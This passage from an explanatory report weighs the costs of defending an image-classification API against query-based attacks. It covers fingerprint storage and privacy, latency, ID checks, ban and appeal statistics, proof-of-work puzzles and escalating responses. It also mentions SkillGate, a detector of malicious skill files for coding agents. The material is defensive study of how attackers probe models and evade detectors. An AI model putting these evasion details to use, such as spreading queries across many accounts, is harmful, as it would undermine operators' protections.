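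An operator can return only labels by default and give scores to customers who explain why they need them. It can then count the requests for scores to see how many customers the change affects.

### What an audit has to store

An audit must keep some record of earlier queries to compare new ones with them. Chen and colleagues chose not to store the pictures themselves, partly because they take up too much space and partly because keeping customers' queries longer than necessary puts the customers' privacy at risk. A million uncompressed pictures of the size in the running example take about 150 GB, while the Blacklight fingerprints of those pictures take less than 2 GB.

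Fingerprints reveal much less than pictures, but they don't fully protect customers' privacy. An employee with access to the secret numbers that Blacklight uses can compute any picture's fingerprint and check whether a customer has recently sent that picture. The customer may want to keep this private if the picture is a medical scan or a photograph of a protest. Someone with those numbers could also guess the contents of plain areas, such as white paper, and check the guess by comparing hashes. A neural network's description, as in the detector by Chen and colleagues, probably reveals more because it is meant to preserve what the picture looks like.

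A query store shared by all accounts can also reveal one customer's activity to another. If the API rejects a photograph that a newspaper has never sent, the newspaper may infer that someone else submitted it recently. A neutral error message helps only if customers also get that message for other reasons.

Li and colleagues suggest choosing a new secret for the hash function whenever the operator clears Blacklight's store. If the operator destroys the old secret, nobody can match new pictures against fingerprints that survive in a backup. A legal request can interrupt this routine. Anthropic explains in its report on government requests that a US agency can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days, but the request doesn't by itself require the company to hand anything over.

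Storing only fingerprints protects customers' privacy but makes it hard to correct mistakes. A reviewer who sees two matching lists of hashes can't tell whether they came from an attack or from a camera. The operator could keep the full picture from each flagged query, but would already have discarded the earlier picture it matched. At the false alarm rate in the first example, keeping flagged pictures for 30 days would mean holding about 330,000 of them, including 300,000 from innocent customers, so a lower false alarm rate would protect privacy as well as access.

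Storing fingerprints of inputs for an audit can conflict with a promise not to retain data. A customer whose contract says the operator deletes every input after answering may reasonably expect the operator to delete the fingerprint too. The operator can exempt such customers from the shared store, which leaves a gap in the audit, or ask them to accept a short retention period for fingerprints. In either case, the contract should specify what the audit stores, for how long, and who can see it.

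### Delay, computing and identity checks

Processing time is a small part of the burden. On an ordinary processor, the detector by Lee and colleagues took about 2.5 minutes to check 30,000 ImageNet queries, or 5 milliseconds each. At that rate, a million queries a day would take about 83 minutes of processor time, compared with 366 hours of human review in the first example. It also needed little memory, at most 7.5 MB for the records it used to find similar queries and 17.9 MB for stored scores. Speed varies between designs, and Li, Zhang and colleagues report that QPA responded up to 11 times faster than the detectors they compared it with.

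The slowest responses matter more to a customer than the average, so an operator should measure the delay that 99% of queries stay below, with the store full and traffic at its peak. Deliberately delaying responses by a minute to slow attackers burdens customers far more than any of these checks.

Identity checks burden people rather than machines. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), which compares two versions of an Anthropic help page, shows that Anthropic was introducing identity verification for a few uses of Claude. Customers without suitable documents may lose access, and others may not want to give a company their passport details. The operator must also protect the sensitive documents it collects. It can measure part of the burden on legitimate users by counting customers who start the check but never finish, though some of them will be fraudsters.

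### Review and appeals

An operator can reject suspicious queries automatically but have a person review the case before suspending anyone. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the true alarms in the first example and 5% of the false ones. They would confirm 950 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so about two in three confirmed alarms would be right, compared with one in eleven before review. The remaining mistakes are a reason to offer appeals as well.

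Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals. The table combines data from its transparency reports of Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

| | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4.2% | 3.3% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.

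These figures cover bans for every kind of violation, so they don't measure the accuracy of a query audit. They also don't show how many bans were mistaken, because more than 95% of the banned users never appealed. About 47,000 people wrongly lost their accounts in the second half of 2025 if 3.3% of all bans were mistakes, but only 1,700 did if the overturned bans were the only mistakes. Innocent users may be more likely to appeal, which would put the true number closer to 1,700, but some probably give up and open a new account. An operator could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

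Customers can contest a ban only if they know what they did to cause it. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting a random number of queries before banning an account so that an attacker can't tell which query triggered the detector, but the delay also hides this from innocent customers. The operator can keep the exact trigger secret and still say that the account sent many similar pictures, which gives a camera company, for example, enough information to explain why it sent them.

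### Test accounts and access for researchers

If customers can register unusual traffic in advance, the operator can avoid many false alarms. In the earlier example, exempting the camera companies from automatic rejection would remove about 8,990 of the 9,980 false alarms, and about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The operator could still compare each company's traffic with its past traffic, because attackers would have a reason to hijack an exempt account.

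*SweepSketch* simulated a content delivery network, whose servers send out files for many websites. All 60 address blocks in the tests triggered alarms, but only in the first minute after a cold start, and the paper concludes that a new content delivery network needs a grace period. Giving every new API customer a grace period would be risky, since Square Attack can finish in 63 queries. Customers should therefore register before their first query, and those who have also passed a check could have a grace period.

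The operator can provide a fixed set of pictures with stored answers for software tests. Developers could use it to check that their programs connect and handle replies correctly, and an attacker would learn nothing about the model beyond its answers to those pictures.

Researchers need access to the real model, and query limits meant to stop attackers can also block studies like the one that recovered the last layer of some OpenAI models. An operator can give researchers named accounts with higher limits and full scores, for an agreed purpose and period. But the operator could then refuse access to its critics. Publishing the criteria and the number of refusals would make such bias easier to notice. Alternatively, an outside body could decide who gets access.

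### Making suspicious queries cost computing time

With proof of work, the customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before the API answers. A common puzzle is to find a number that, when hashed with the query, produces a hash starting with b zero bits. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/2ᵇ, so the computer needs 2ᵇ guesses on average. The operator can check the solution with one hash, and can increase b when a query looks suspicious.

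The table assumes a computer that makes ten million guesses a second.

| Suspicion | b | Average time per query | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.1 seconds | under 2 minutes |
| Medium | 25 | 3.4 seconds | 56 minutes |
| High | 30 | 107 seconds | 30 hours |

At the highest level, an attack of 63 queries would take almost two hours on one computer. But if an hour of processor time costs five cents, solving the puzzles for 1,000 queries costs only $1.50, which wouldn't deter anyone planning a large fraud. Attackers can also shorten the wait by using many processors or specialised hardware, while an honest customer with an old phone has to wait longer than the times in the table.

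False alarms also require a lot of computation. If a camera sends one frame a second and the detector flags 90% of the frames as highly suspicious, the camera would need about 97 such processors to keep up. Before using this method, an operator should measure solving times on its customers' slowest devices and exempt registered traffic.

### Matching the response to the evidence

For legitimate users, the number of false alarms matters less than what happens after each one. Skill files give coding agents extra instructions, and *SkillGate* (2026) compares detectors of malicious ones. Its own detector wrongly flagged an average of 17 out of 1,500 harmless files but rated only three of them serious enough to block. A competing detector flagged 11 but put them all in its most severe category, so a policy of blocking severe cases would have stopped all 11. SkillGate would therefore have interrupted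 developers less often, and it also caught over four times as many malicious files.

An operator of an image API could use a similar scale.

| Evidence | Response | What an innocent customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| One match | Reject the query | One answer |
| Five matches in 1,000 queries | Return labels without scores, or require proof of work | Scores or time |
| Twenty matches in 1,000 queries | Slow the account down and start a review | More time, and some privacy |
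| A reviewer confirms an attack | Suspend the account and offer an appeal | Access, if the reviewer is wrong |

At a false positive rate of 0.1% per query, most customers who send 1,000 queries would have at least one false match, but only about four in 1,000 would have five or more. These figures would be different for customers who send camera frames or bursts of photographs, because errors on those images aren't independent.

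OpenAI similarly suggests that companies building products on its API set a usage limit for each user, with a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

Escalating responses work poorly if each new account starts with the mildest, because an attacker with fifty accounts would get fifty sets of mild responses. The operator can add up matches across accounts that share a payment card, but should first check whether the accounts belong to one customer with several legitimate uses.
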